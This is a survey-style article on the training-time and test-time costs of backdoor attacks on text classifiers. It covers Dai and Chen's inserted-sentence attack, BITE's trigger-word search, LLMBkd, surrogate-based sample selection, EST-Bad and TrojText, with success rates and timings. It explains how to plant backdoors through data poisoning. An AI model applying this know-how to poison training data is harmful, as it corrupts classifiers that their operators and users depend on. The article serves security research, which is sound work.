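# Training-time and test-time costs of backdoor attacks on text classifiers

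## How a trigger-based backdoor works and where its costs fall

A backdoor attack makes a text classifier mislabel texts that contain a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word, sentence, writing style or sentence structure. The attacker plants altered texts in the data that somebody else will use to train the classifier. The trained classifier labels ordinary text correctly, but it gives texts with the trigger a label the attacker chose, called the target label. The backdoor is this planted behaviour.

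A backdoor takes the attacker effort at two stages. They alter the training texts once, before the victim starts training, and later apply the trigger to every text they want the classifier to misclassify. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025), no other attack in the literature requires control of both the training data and the test data.

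### How a classifier picks up a backdoor

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or legitimate for an email. To build one, a developer collects texts with correct labels and runs an algorithm that adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its labels match the given ones.

Many backdoor experiments start from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained it on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, largely by hiding words and having the model predict them. A developer then fine-tunes BERT for one task by adding a single output layer, which turns BERT's numerical summary of a text into a probability for each label, and continuing to train the model on labelled examples. For each example, the training algorithm computes a loss, which is large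 when the model gave the correct label a low probability. It then adjusts all the parameters (110 million in the smaller version) slightly to reduce the loss.

Backdoors depend on the fact that any feature that predicts the label helps reduce the training loss, even if it is unrelated to the text's meaning. If an irrelevant sentence appears in 100 training reviews, all labeled "positive", a model that relies on the sentence will do better in training than one that ignores it.

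Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, put a number on such a link. (BITE is the name of their attack, which spreads its trigger over many ordinary words.) For a given word, let f be the number of training texts that contain it, p the share of those texts with the target label, and p₀ the share of the whole training set with the target label. The word's score is

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / f)

A score near zero means that the word appears under the target label about as often as expected by chance. In a training set split evenly between two labels, the irrelevant sentence above would score (1 − 0.5) / √(0.25 / 100) = 10 (this example is not from the paper). The defence that Gupta and colleagues propose treats any word that scores above 3 as a possible trigger and deletes it.

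Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, looked for signs of this link inside backdoored models. BERT and related models use attention, a set of weights that determine how much each word contributes to the model's interpretation of the others. When the trigger was present, some parts of the backdoored models shifted weight to it from meaningful words such as "brilliant". Removing those parts improved accuracy on triggered texts, so the shift seems to help cause the wrong labels.

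### One attack from start to finish

*A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (Dai and Chen, 2019) describes an early and very simple example. The attack targeted an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes a text word by word while keeping a memory of earlier words. The model classified film reviews from the website IMDB as positive or negative, with 10,000 reviews for training and another 10,000 for testing. The attacker wanted it to classify negative reviews as positive.

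First the attacker picks a neutral sentence that could occur in any film review. This sentence is an insertion trigger, a fixed piece of text added to an otherwise unchanged input. The attacker inserts it at a random position in each of some negative reviews, changes their labels to "positive" and gets these poisoned samples into the training set.

The victim then trains the classifier as usual, checks its accuracy on clean reviews, finds nothing wrong and deploys it. The attacker is not involved in this stage and does not need to know anything about the model's design.

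Finally, the attacker writes or obtains a negative review, inserts the same sentence and submits it. Dai and Chen suggest inserting the sentence where it reads naturally, so that a user who notices the misclassification will not spot the cause. This requires a person or program to find a suitable place in each new text. Random insertion, which Dai and Chen used for the training samples, needs only a trivial program.

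The experiments used trigger sentences of three lengths. Each backdoor was tested on 300 triggered reviews, and the results were averaged over five runs. Each percentage is the share of triggered reviews that the classifier labeled positive.

| Poisoned reviews | 5-word trigger | 10-word trigger | 15-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.5% of training set) | 57.5% | 72.6% | 78.4% |
| 100 (1%) | 82.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% |
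| 200 (2%) | 96.8% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| 500 (5%) | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

A clean model classified 84.5% of ordinary reviews correctly, and every backdoored model came within about one percentage point of that. The table also shows that the attack worked about as well with 100 poisoned reviews and a 15-word trigger as with 200 poisoned reviews and a 5-word trigger. The attacker therefore has some room to prepare fewer training samples in exchange for a longer, more conspicuous addition to every later input, or to do the reverse.

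### The terms of measurement

The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned samples divided by the size of the training set. Much of the attacker's work at the training stage depends on this rate, since the attacker has to alter each poisoned text.

Clean accuracy and attack success rate measure how well the attack worked. Clean accuracy is the backdoored classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The attacker wants to keep it from falling, because a drop would give the victim a reason to inspect the classifier more closely. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs from non-target classes that the classifier assigns to the target label. Texts already in the target class don't count, since the classifier should give them that label anyway.

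An attack's success rate should, however, be compared with the rate on an unpoisoned model, which can be well above zero. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, ran four attacks on BERT at poisoning rates from zero to 20%. With no poisoned samples, the model still assigned the target label to around 20% of the triggered texts, because classifiers make mistakes and adding or rewriting text causes more of them. Gupta and colleagues report a success rate of 17.0% for a writing-style trigger at a 1% poisoning rate. The two set-ups differ, but the poisoning in that case may not have raised the success rate at all.

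Backdoor attacks also differ in whether they change labels. In a dirty-label attack, such as Dai and Chen's, the attacker takes texts from another class and changes their labels to the target label, so anyone who rereads the data will find negative reviews labelled positive. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only texts that already belong to the target class. Their labels stay correct, so inspecting the labels won't reveal the attack. Clean-label attacks also suit cases where someone else assigns the labels, as when antivirus tools label files that outsiders submit.

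Keeping the labels correct helps hide the poisoning, but it weakens the link the model learns between the trigger and the target label, because the text of a positive review already predicts "positive" without the trigger. Cui and colleagues found clean-label attacks less effective at the same poisoning rate, and NIST notes that they typically need more poisoned samples. A clean-label attacker therefore tends to do more one-off work to reach the same success rate.

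### SST-2, the usual test bed

Most of the published timings come from SST-2, a dataset of short film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. It is the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues described in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013). They took 11,855 sentences from the website Rotten Tomatoes and had three people judge the sentiment of every phrase. The backdoor papers use 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing, with an average length of about 19 words.

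These sizes determine how much work any timing covers. At a 1% poisoning rate, the attacker alters 69 training sentences. With "positive" as the target label, the test of the attack uses the 912 negative sentences in the test set. The name SST-2 also refers to a larger version in GLUE, a widely used benchmark collection, which Devlin and colleagues list with 67,000 training examples. One percent of that would be 670 poisoned samples, nearly ten times as many.

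The sentences in SST-2 are also short. Cui and colleagues give an average of 232 words for IMDB reviews and 695 for the emails in a spam dataset. Text length hardly matters when the trigger is one inserted sentence, but a paraphrase trigger takes longer to apply to a longer text because a model has to rewrite the whole text in the attacker's chosen style or sentence structure. Timings from SST-2 therefore probably understate how long paraphrase attacks take on longer texts.

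### Who pays for what

The attacker's bill for an attack on N inputs has two parts:

total cost = training-stage cost + N × per-input cost

The training-stage cost covers everything the attacker does to prepare the poisoned samples, including altering the texts. Some attacks also search for good trigger words or for the most useful samples to poison, and some of these train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the victim's classifier, to guide the choice. The per-input cost is the work of adding the trigger to one text at test time. Gupta and colleagues make the same distinction, describing the first as a one-time cost that the attacker can incur offline and the second as linear in the number of inputs, at about 1.3 seconds each for BITE. Dividing the training-stage cost by the per-input cost gives the break-even number, the number of inputs at which the total cost of adding triggers equals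 the training-stage cost.

The same trade-off between setup and per-text costs arises in ordinary uses of classifiers. *Selecting Between BERT and GPT for Text Classification in Political Science Research* (2024) compares fine-tuning BERT, which has an upfront cost but then costs very little per text, with prompting the large model GPT-4o, which costs nothing to set up but more per text. In one experiment, the total cost of simple prompting reached that of fine-tuning after only 150 to 200 texts.

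The victim trains the backdoored model, so the attacker needs no compute for this step. Devlin and colleagues report that fine-tuning BERT takes no more than an hour on a single Google Cloud TPU, or a few hours on a GPU. The victim would have done this training anyway, and a few dozen altered sentences add almost nothing to it.

This division holds only when the attacker tampers with data and leaves the training to the victim. Cui and colleagues describe two other attacks, in which the attacker publishes a poisoned pre-trained or fine-tuned model for others to download. The attacker then controls the training but also has to do it. The costs counted here are for the data-poisoning case and assume, as Gupta and colleagues do, that the attacker can change part of the training data and submit texts to the deployed model but cannot influence the training process.

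Time measured on the attacker's computer covers only the work of altering texts the attacker already has. It leaves out getting the altered texts into the victim's training set. That step may be easy, because developers often take data from public dataset hubs or user-written sites, and NIST notes that an attacker with limited funds could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training. If the training data comes from a private company's labelled archive, this step could be the hardest part of the attack.

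Timings also leave out the knowledge of the victim's data that some attacks need. The full version of BITE needs word counts from the entire training set. When Gupta and colleagues restricted the attacker to the texts it would contribute, the success rate on SST-2 fell from 62.8% to 32.3%. Timings also exclude building the paraphrasing models, which attackers can usually download, and the hours spent on triggers that failed.

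### Two other meanings of a test-time attack

Writers on machine-learning security also use "test-time attack" for methods that require quite different work from the attacker. The most common is the adversarial example, an input that the attacker modifies until a normally trained model gets it wrong. Because the attacker hasn't poisoned the model, they have to find a weakness it already has. As Gupta and colleagues point out, this usually means a computationally intensive search for each input, possibly with many queries to the victim's model. A backdoor attacker avoids that search by doing work at the training stage, so they know in advance what change to make and submit the text only once.

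*TrojText* (Lou, Liu and Feng, 2023) is a more confusing case because it does plant a backdoor, and it uses "test-time" to mean when the backdoor is inserted. The attacker waits until the victim has deployed a clean model, then changes some of its parameters in the computer's memory by flipping individual bits. This requires a sample of test texts but no training data, and the attacker must know the model's parameters and where they are stored in memory.

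On SST-2, Lou and colleagues' TrojText attack changed 151 of BERT's parameters, or 611 bits. The share of triggered sentences that received the target label rose from 53.9% to 92.6%, while accuracy on clean sentences fell from 92.3% to 89.8%. (Their definition of success includes sentences already in the target class, which probably explains the initial 53.9%.) An attacker who uses TrojText has to find and flip bits instead of poisoning a training set, but still has to rewrite every input with a paraphrasing model, because the trigger is a sentence structure.

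## The one-off cost of poisoning the training set

Before the victim trains anything, the attacker has up to four jobs to do: set up the tools, search for a good trigger, select the training texts that will carry it, and alter those texts. The training-stage cost is their sum:

training-stage cost = setup + trigger search + sample selection + (number of poisoned samples × cost of altering one text)

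The last term is the only one that always grows with the poisoning rate. An attacker who poisons 5% of SST-2 instead of 1% has to alter 346 sentences instead of 69, but can use the same software and usually the same trigger.

| Part | What the attacker does | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Installs software and obtains a model for rewriting texts | Whether somebody has already published a suitable model |
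| Trigger search | Compares candidate words, styles or sentence structures | The number of candidates and, in BITE, the number of poisoned samples |
| Sample selection | Scores training texts by how useful they would be as poisoned samples | Mainly the size of the training set |
| Alteration | Adds the trigger to each selected text | The poisoning rate and, for paraphrase triggers, the length of the texts |

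The simplest attacks, such as Dai and Chen's inserted sentence, do little more than alter the texts, and a program can alter hundreds of them in well under a second. More elaborate attacks need extra time for search or selection, either to make the trigger harder to notice or to get a higher success rate from the same number of poisoned samples.

### Setup

For a word or sentence trigger, setup takes almost no work. A style trigger needs a paraphrasing model, and published timings leave out the work of building it. StyleBkd, an earlier style attack, relies on collecting texts in the style and training a style-transfer model on them (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023, *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries*). Gupta and colleagues took one minute to prepare the 69 poisoned samples for a style attack on SST-2, so that figure cannot include training such a model. An attacker who wants Biblical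 English can use the model that other researchers have built. For a style that nobody has modelled, collecting texts and training could easily be the largest part of the training-stage work.

Large language models remove most of this work. LLMBkd, an attack by You and colleagues, uses GPT-3.5 to rewrite each text in a named style and needs no style data or training. They tried 14 styles, including those of lawyers and sports commentators, while the StyleBkd experiments covered five.

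With so many styles available, though, the attacker has to find out which one works. When You and colleagues poisoned 1% of SST-2, LLMBkd's success rate was 92.0% with Biblical style but only 26.1% with the style of tweets. To test a style in advance, the attacker has to poison a copy of the data, train a classifier on it and measure the success rate. Training one RoBERTa (a later variant of BERT) classifier on SST-2 took the researchers 0.22 hours on an A100 graphics card. At that rate, testing 14 styles once each would take about three hours of training, plus the time to rewrite the texts.

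### How BITE searches for trigger words

BITE automates the search for a trigger. To make poisoned sentences read naturally, it adds each trigger word only where it fits, so the search has to consider both the words and the places where they could go.

The sample selection costs almost nothing. The code that Gupta and colleagues released fixes which texts to poison in a separate step, before the search begins. The search then repeats four steps:

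1. A masked language model, which predicts hidden words from their context, proposes changes to the texts. The program hides the word at each position and collects the model's suggestions for a replacement. It also opens a gap at each position and collects suggestions for a new word.
2. The program discards unlikely suggestions (those with a probability below 0.03). It also discards changes that alter the sentence's meaning too much, as measured by a second, smaller model.
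3. It calculates how strongly each remaining candidate word could point to the target label and picks the word with the highest score.
4. It makes the changes that introduce this word, adds the word to the trigger list and starts again with the updated texts.

The loop ends when no remaining word has a positive score.

The score in step 3 is the z-score from the first section, calculated for the data as they would look after poisoning. Let a be the number of target-label texts that would contain the word if the attacker made every available change that introduces it, and b the number of other texts that contain it. With p₀ as before, the highest score the word can reach is

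z_max = (a / (a + b) − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / (a + b))

With this formula, the program only needs to count the changes that introduce a given word, instead of comparing every possible combination of changes, the number of which grows exponentially with the number of changes. BITE is a clean-label attack, so b never changes, and each extra appearance of the word in a target-label text raises the word's score. The best combination for that word is therefore all the changes that introduce it.

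At a 5% poisoning rate, one of the top trigger words was a common adverb that originally appeared 67 times in positive sentences and 27 times in negative ones, which gives a z-score of about 3.7 (calculated from the published counts). BITE added it 124 times to positive sentences, and the score rose to 10.5. Another top word originally appeared 4 times in positive sentences and 7 times in negative ones, so it leaned slightly towards the negative label. BITE added it 137 times, enough to put it in about 40% of the poisoned sentences if no sentence received it twice.

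### Why the search costs more than a known trigger

Inserting a fixed sentence requires no model, and a paraphrase trigger requires one rewrite per text. BITE needs dozens of predictions per text just to list the possible changes. An average SST-2 sentence has about 19 words to replace and 20 gaps to fill, which takes 39 predictions. That makes about 2,700 predictions per round for 69 sentences and about 13,500 for 346. These are estimates from the description of the algorithm and leave out the similarity check on each proposed change.

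The rounds also depend on each other. Adding a word changes the sentence, which affects what the language model suggests for neighbouring positions, so the program can't choose all the trigger words at once. On SST-2 at a 1% rate, the whole process took Gupta and colleagues 12 minutes, compared with one minute for the style attack and three for an attack based on sentence structure.

At a 5% poisoning rate, BITE completed 6,390 rounds, each adding one word to its trigger list. BITE cannot have inserted most of these words into any training text. The attack limits the changes to each sentence to 35% of its words, so 346 sentences of average length allow at most about 2,340 changes. The top five words account for 602 of them. Even if every other change introduced a different word, at least 4,600 of the 6,390 words would be unused. This bound is a calculation, since Gupta and colleagues don't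 report the number of unused words, but they list the bottom five and show that BITE inserted none of them.

The unused words are on the list because of small imbalances in the original data. The word in last place appeared in 12 positive sentences and 11 negative ones. That positive share is barely above the average for the training set, where about 52% of sentences are positive, so the word's z-score is just above zero. The loop continues as long as any score is positive.

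Thousands of rounds therefore altered no text. How much computation they took depends on how the program handles the language model's suggestions. The published algorithm collects new suggestions in every round, which at the 5% rate would add up to about 86 million predictions. A program could avoid most of these by storing the suggestions and updating them only for the sentences that the last round changed. Whether Gupta and colleagues' code does this is unclear from its instructions.

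The measured time suggests that it does something like this. The length of the trigger list at the 1% rate isn't known, but it is probably thousands of words, because most of the words at the 5% rate came from imbalances that exist whatever the poisoning rate. If the list had about 6,000 words, 12 minutes would leave around a tenth of a second per round, which is very little time for 2,700 predictions and the similarity checks on a single graphics card.

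BITE alters the texts as it searches, so the computation for searching and altering can't be separated. Both take more computation as the poisoning rate rises, because each poisoned sentence adds positions for the language model to fill. The number of rounds depends more on the vocabulary of the training set than on the poisoning rate.

### Choosing which texts to poison

In a clean-label attack, some poisoned samples are much more useful than others. As You and colleagues explain, texts that are easy to classify, such as a review full of praise, have small loss gradients, so they barely change the model's parameters during training. A review that looks negative but has the label "positive" produces a larger loss, which the model can reduce by learning the trigger.

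To find such texts, You and colleagues train a classifier on clean data and use it to estimate the probability that each candidate has the target label. They then poison the training set with the candidates that have the lowest probabilities. The classifier is a surrogate for the victim's model, so this version of the attack assumes the attacker knows what type of model the victim will use.

LLMBkd applies this method after rewriting the texts. On SST-2, the attacker has the language model rewrite all 6,920 training sentences in the trigger style. Negative sentences can also be used, because the language model makes their content positive. The surrogate then scores the rewritten sentences, and at a 1% poisoning rate the attacker keeps 69 and discards the other 6,851. Without selection, the attacker would need only 69 rewrites.

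The extra rewriting multiplies the work by 100, but it raises the bill only from 3 cents to about $2.70, at the roughly 0.04 cents per rewrite that You and colleagues' spending implies. The benefit is also small for LLMBkd in Biblical style. The success rate was 92.0% in the paper's opening comparison, which appears to use unselected samples, and 96.7% with selection. The researchers say that rewriting the whole training set can be excessive.

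Selection made far more difference for an inserted sentence. The success rate was 19.2% in the opening comparison and 86.1% with selection. A program can insert a sentence into all 6,920 texts almost instantly, so the attacker's only substantial work is on the surrogate.

### The cost of a surrogate model

No paper here gives a separate training time for the surrogate, but You and colleagues report how long the victim models took to train. A surrogate of the same type, trained on the same data, should take about as long.

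| Dataset | Training texts | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 6,920 | 0.15 hours | 0.22 hours |
| HSOL (abusive tweets) | 5,823 | 0.12 hours | 0.14 hours |
| ToxiGen (machine-written hate speech) | 7,168 | 0.12 hours | 0.15 hours |
| AG News (news topics) | 108,000 | 4.00 hours | 5.50 hours |

On SST-2, the surrogate would take 9 to 13 minutes, about as long as BITE's whole search at a 1% rate, though the two experiments used different graphics cards. RoBERTa took 25 times as long on AG News as on SST-2, although AG News has only about 16 times as many texts. A likely reason is that the researchers used batches of 10 texts for AG News and 32 for the other datasets, so training required more updates for the same amount of text.

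The poisoning rate does not affect these times, because an attacker has to train the same surrogate to choose 69 sentences as to choose 690. Selection therefore takes more time per altered text at low poisoning rates, even though that is where the attacker most needs each poisoned sample to be effective.

Like the full version of BITE, selection with a surrogate requires access to the victim's training data or a substitute for it. The published times don't include obtaining either.

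### How much selection can achieve

In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) tested selection more broadly. They trained a BERT surrogate, used it to score the original target-label texts, and altered only the texts they selected. At their 2% poisoning rate, this means altering 138 SST-2 sentences, whereas LLMBkd rewrites thousands of sentences before choosing among them. Because the surrogate scores the texts before they are altered, its scores may be less accurate for attacks that rewrite a text completely.

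The researchers compared random selection with three methods. The most successful, which they call Minimum, chooses the texts to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability of having the target label. The other two choose texts for which that probability is just above or just below 50%. The experiments covered 48 configurations, combining four types of classifier, three datasets and four triggers (an inserted word, an inserted sentence, a style and a sentence structure).

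| Selection method | Mean attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.422 |
| Minimum | 0.677 |
| Just above 50% | 0.552 |
| Just below 50% | 0.531 |

The gain from 0.422 to 0.677 probably overstates the effect of selection. In six configurations, the randomly poisoned model had a success rate of exactly zero and an accuracy of 86.0% on hate speech or 49.9% on SST-2. One would expect these results from a classifier that gives every text the same label, so training probably failed for reasons that had little to do with the trigger. Without those six configurations, the mean rises from 0.482 to 0.677 (recalculated from the published results). This is still a large improvement for an attack that alters the same number of texts in the same way.

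The results varied widely between configurations. On IMDB's long film reviews, selection raised the success rate of an inserted word from 6.5% to 93.9% for BERT but didn't help for RoBERTa, where the rate was 6.1% before and 5.3% after. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's model can't be sure of getting the average benefit.

The attack's success also depends on the choice of surrogate. When Kirci and Gursoy used BERT to choose reviews from IMDB for the inserted-sentence attack, the success rate against RoBERTa was 90.3%. DistilBERT, a version of BERT with half as many layers, did as well as the larger models, with 91.0%. But with an LSTM, the older type of network that Dai and Chen attacked, the success rate was only 5.0%. An attacker can therefore save some time by using a smaller surrogate, but can't use just any text classifier.

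### Paying once instead of for every input

Sample selection can also reduce the attacker's work at test time. A simple trigger takes almost no effort to add to an input, but in clean-label attacks it often fails to produce a reliable backdoor. If selecting better samples makes the backdoor reliable, the attacker can do that extra work once and then use the simple trigger for every input.

Kirci and Gursoy provide some evidence for this by comparing inserted words and sentences with BITE on three types of classifier and the same three datasets. An inserted word with Minimum selection had a higher success rate than BITE in all nine cases. On SST-2 with BERT, for example, it reached 99.5%, compared with 62.4% for BITE. An inserted sentence with the same selection method had a higher success rate than BITE in five of the nine cases.

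However, the inserted word beat BITE in seven of the nine cases even when Kirci and Gursoy chose the samples at random, so selection was not always responsible for its advantage. The two exceptions were BERT and DistilBERT on IMDB, where random choice produced success rates below 8% and selection with the surrogate raised them to 90% or more. The attacker may therefore not need the surrogate on short texts, but on long ones it can turn a useless trigger into a reliable one.

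At test time, BITE has to run its language model again for every input, which takes about 1.3 seconds each time, whereas a program can insert a fixed word in a tiny fraction of that time. Training a BERT surrogate on SST-2 takes about nine minutes and replaces BITE's own search, which takes about 12 minutes, so the attacker's initial work takes no longer.

The attacker gives up some stealth in return, because the inserted words in these experiments are meaningless strings of letters that a person reading the data could easily spot. Gupta and colleagues left fixed insertions out of their comparison for this reason. They assume that the victim will read some of the training data and some of the inputs. If nobody does, the attacker has little reason to use BITE instead of fixed insertions.

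### Better triggers and fewer poisoned samples

Other researchers have used one-off computation to reduce the number of poisoned samples needed. In *Efficient Trigger Word Insertion*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) look for a single word that already pushes a clean classifier towards the target label. Poisoning then only has to strengthen an existing link between the word and the label rather than create one.

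Testing every word in the vocabulary on many texts would take a long time. The researchers therefore use the gradient of a clean surrogate's loss to estimate which words would raise the target label's probability most. The gradient describes how small changes to the trigger word's numerical representation would affect the predictions. They test only the few words with the best estimates, then repeat the process starting from the best one. The search needs a trained surrogate, but the amount of computation doesn't depend on how many texts the attacker later poisons.

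The words it finds are closely related to the target label, such as words of praise for positive film reviews and sports terms for sports news. On SST-2, inserting them made a clean model predict the target label about 28 percentage points more often, so the final success rate partly reflects a weakness that existed before the poisoning. A word of praise can also change the apparent meaning of a negative review.

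Zeng and colleagues combined this search with a method for selecting which samples to poison. They start with a random pool, remove the samples that a model most confidently assigns to the target label, replace them with new random ones, and repeat. With both methods and the labels changed to the target label, 10 poisoned samples were enough for a success rate of 90.2% on SST-2 and 97.4% on AG News. Without the sample selection, 10 samples gave a success rate of about 80%.

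Clean-label attacks still needed more. Zeng and colleagues reached 93.5% on SST-2 by poisoning 3% of the positive sentences, which is about 1.5% of the training set, or a little over 100 sentences. (They give clean-label rates as shares of the target class, so their percentages look higher than those in most other papers.)

The repeated selection takes a lot of computation. In a follow-up paper, *Large Language Models are Good Attackers*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) say that the earlier attack needed "tens of times more computing resources" and call it impractical for real-world use. Their new attack, EST-Bad, still searches for a trigger word but selects the samples in a single pass. It uses a pre-trained model to compare each text with and without the trigger. If the attacker changes the labels, the best samples are those that the trigger changes least, because the classifier is then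 trained on two very similar texts with different labels and has to rely on the trigger to tell them apart. In a clean-label attack, the best samples are those that the trigger changes most.

When labels were changed, EST-Bad reached a 91.6% success rate on SST-2 with 15 poisoned samples, or 0.22% of the training set. The clean-label version exceeded 90% at a poisoning rate of 1%. At a rate of 0.3%, or about 21 samples with changed labels, a rare word without any optimisation reached 52.8%, the earlier attack by Zeng and colleagues reached 95.6%, and EST-Bad reached 93.5%.

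Li and colleagues say the new selection method requires minimal computation, but this depends on how the attacker adds the trigger. The published algorithm adds it to every training text before choosing any. This takes almost no computation if a program just inserts the word, but EST-Bad has a large language model rewrite the text so that the word fits in naturally. Applied literally, the algorithm would then require 6,920 rewrites to choose 15 samples, or about 460 for each one used. As in LLMBkd, lowering the poisoning rate wouldn't reduce the number of rewrites.

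Li and colleagues found that the search led to different trigger words under different random starting conditions. Some worked better than others, and they conclude that finding the best one takes several runs.

These methods probably take more computing time than they save. Suppose an attacker can poison 10 samples instead of 69. Altering the other 59 would have taken almost no time with an inserted word and, going by the time Gupta and colleagues measured, less than a minute with a style trigger. But training a BERT surrogate on SST-2 takes about nine minutes, and the search for a trigger word starts only after that.

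Zeng and colleagues argue that making fewer changes makes the attack easier to carry out and harder to detect, and the timings don't reflect either advantage. An attacker who can place only a handful of texts in the victim's dataset may therefore be willing to spend hours of computing time making them effective, while one who can contribute thousands has much less to gain from doing so.

### A comparison with image attacks

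Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, found that the time clean-label attacks take to generate poisoned images varies widely. Six attacks that train models or optimise the trigger generally needed between 1,000 and 100,000 seconds. On a dataset of 100 types of photographs, three of them took at least 100,000 seconds, or nearly 28 hours. The Checkerboard attack took less than 0.1 seconds on every dataset.

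Checkerboard is fast because its designers derived the trigger mathematically. In most photographs, neighbouring pixels have similar brightness, so a pattern that makes every other pixel slightly lighter and the rest slightly darker stands out statistically, even when it is faint to the eye. The designers proved that this pattern maximises their chosen measure of distinctiveness under a simplified model of natural images. The attacker can write the pattern down without any data or training and add it to each picture.

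The fast trigger also worked better than most of the slower ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training pictures, 20 poisoned pictures gave a success rate of 95.7%. None of the other attacks with the same limit on visible changes got above about 10%. An older attack that adds a fixed wave pattern also took less than 0.1 seconds, but its success rate on CIFAR-10 was 0.4%.

Yang and colleagues also note that the measured time for BAAT, an attack in their comparison that uses a generative model to edit features of the pictures, excludes the training of that model. Like the missing training time for style-transfer models, this omission understates the total time needed to set up the attack.

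The Checkerboard result doesn't carry over directly to text. An attacker can add the same faint pattern to any picture but can't add a word to a sentence faintly, so any trigger in a text has to be a visible change. The time that BITE and the paraphrase attacks take goes into making that change look natural. The closest equivalent to a fixed pattern is a fixed word or sentence, which is just as quick to apply but much easier to see.

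Even so, text attacks vary about as widely in the time they take. Inserting a sentence into 69 texts takes a fraction of a second, while training a RoBERTa surrogate for AG News takes 5.5 hours, or about 20,000 seconds. At low poisoning rates, the time spent at the training stage therefore depends far more on whether the attacker trains a model or searches for a trigger than on how many texts the attacker alters.

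## The cost of adding the trigger to each test input

Once the victim has deployed the classifier, the attacker has to add the trigger to every text they want misclassified. The attacker chose the trigger before the victim trained the model, so this stage requires no search or surrogate model. The work per text depends mainly on the type of trigger.

| Type of trigger | What the attacker runs for each text | Model runs for a 19-word sentence |
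|---|---|---|
| Fixed word or sentence | A program that pastes it in | None |
| Ordinary words chosen to fit (BITE) | A language model that proposes changes and a program that picks from them | About 300 predictions |
| Sentence structure | A parser, then a paraphrasing model | One parse and one rewrite |
| Style | A style-transfer model or a large language model | One rewrite |
| Traces of machine translation | A translation model or service | Two translations |

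The last column is an estimate based on the descriptions of the attacks. BITE's 300 predictions take less time than the number suggests because the language model can fill many positions in parallel, while a model that rewrites a sentence has to generate the words one at a time.

### Pasting in a fixed trigger

Adding a fixed trigger takes a program almost no time, even on long texts. In *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) inserted one rare word into each SST-2 sentence and five into each IMDB review. Fixed-word and fixed-sentence triggers both had success rates of at least 99.4% against BERT on all five of their datasets. However, the researchers made the attack easier by poisoning about 15% of the training set and changing the labels.

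Adding the trigger takes more work if the attacker wants the text to read naturally. Dai and Chen suggest finding a natural place for the trigger sentence, which takes a person at least a few seconds per text. The EST-Bad attack uses a large language model to work its trigger word into the text, so adding that one word takes as much computation as a full rewrite.

### How BITE alters a test sentence

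BITE's list of trigger words is complete before the first test input arrives, with the words most strongly linked to the target label at the top. For each new sentence, the program that Gupta and colleagues describe works as follows:

1. The masked language model proposes replacements and additions, and the program filters them as it did at the training stage.
2. The program takes the first word on the trigger list and looks for a proposed change that would introduce it. If there is none, it tries the next word.
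3. If it finds one, it makes the change and protects the new word from later changes. It then runs the language model again, because the altered sentence may have room for different words.
4. It carries on down the list from there.

The program doesn't look for the best combination of words. It simply takes the highest-ranked word that fits, then the next.

BITE allows 0.35 changes per word, so a 19-word sentence can have at most six (0.35 × 19 = 6.65). The language model therefore runs at most seven times, once at the start and once after each change. The first run covers 39 positions, and each added word creates two more. This gives 273 predictions if all six changes are replacements and 315 if they are all additions.

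The program must also check how much each proposed change alters the sentence's meaning. The 0.03 probability threshold leaves at most 33 suggestions per position, so the first run produces at most 1,287 changes to check, and usually far fewer. These checks may well take longer than the predictions.

One of the published examples has six changes, three replacements and three additions, in a sentence of six words and three punctuation marks, where the rule would allow at most three. The example would fit the rule if the program applied the limit to replacements and additions separately. In that case, a 19-word sentence could take twelve changes and would need about twice as many predictions.

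### Why a long trigger list need not be slow

At a 5% poisoning rate, BITE's list had 6,390 words. If the program ran the language model once for every word, a single 19-word sentence would need about 250,000 predictions.

It avoids this because the model has already proposed all the possible changes before the program checks the list of trigger words. The program then only needs to look up whether a trigger word is among those changes, and a computer can do thousands of such lookups in a few milliseconds. The model runs again only when a word fits, and the limit on changes keeps the number of those runs small.

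The order of the list also helps because the top words are adverbs that fit into most sentences, so the program can often use up its allowance early. According to Gupta and colleagues, words far down the list are added only when too few of the higher-ranked ones fit, which is rare. This is why the time per input, about 1.3 seconds on SST-2, doesn't depend on the poisoning rate, even though the list may change with it.

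### Timings for rewriting a whole text

Li and colleagues report the most detailed timings for paraphrase triggers. In their attack, BGMAttack, a generative model rewrites the text without the attacker choosing a style or sentence structure. The classifier learns to associate the model's typical phrasing with the target label.

The researchers tried three models for rewriting the texts. ChatGPT (the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5) paraphrased each text. mBART, a translation model, translated it into another language and back. A version of BART trained to summarise news articles produced a summary. They ran mBART and BART on their own server with an NVIDIA A40 graphics card.

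For comparison, they also timed two older attacks. One imposes a sentence structure with a paraphrasing model called SCPN, and the other translates the text into Chinese and back with Google Translate. The table gives the average seconds per text.

| Dataset | Average length in words | Sentence structure (SCPN) | Google Translate | mBART | BART | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 19.3 | 2.77 | 1.69 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 2.20 |
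| AG News (news topics) | 38.4 | 3.42 | 1.91 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 3.10 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 78.5 | 10.64 | 1.92 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 5.30 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 135.6 | 49.08 | 2.02 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 11.15 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231.1 | 76.88 | 2.45 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 12.85 |
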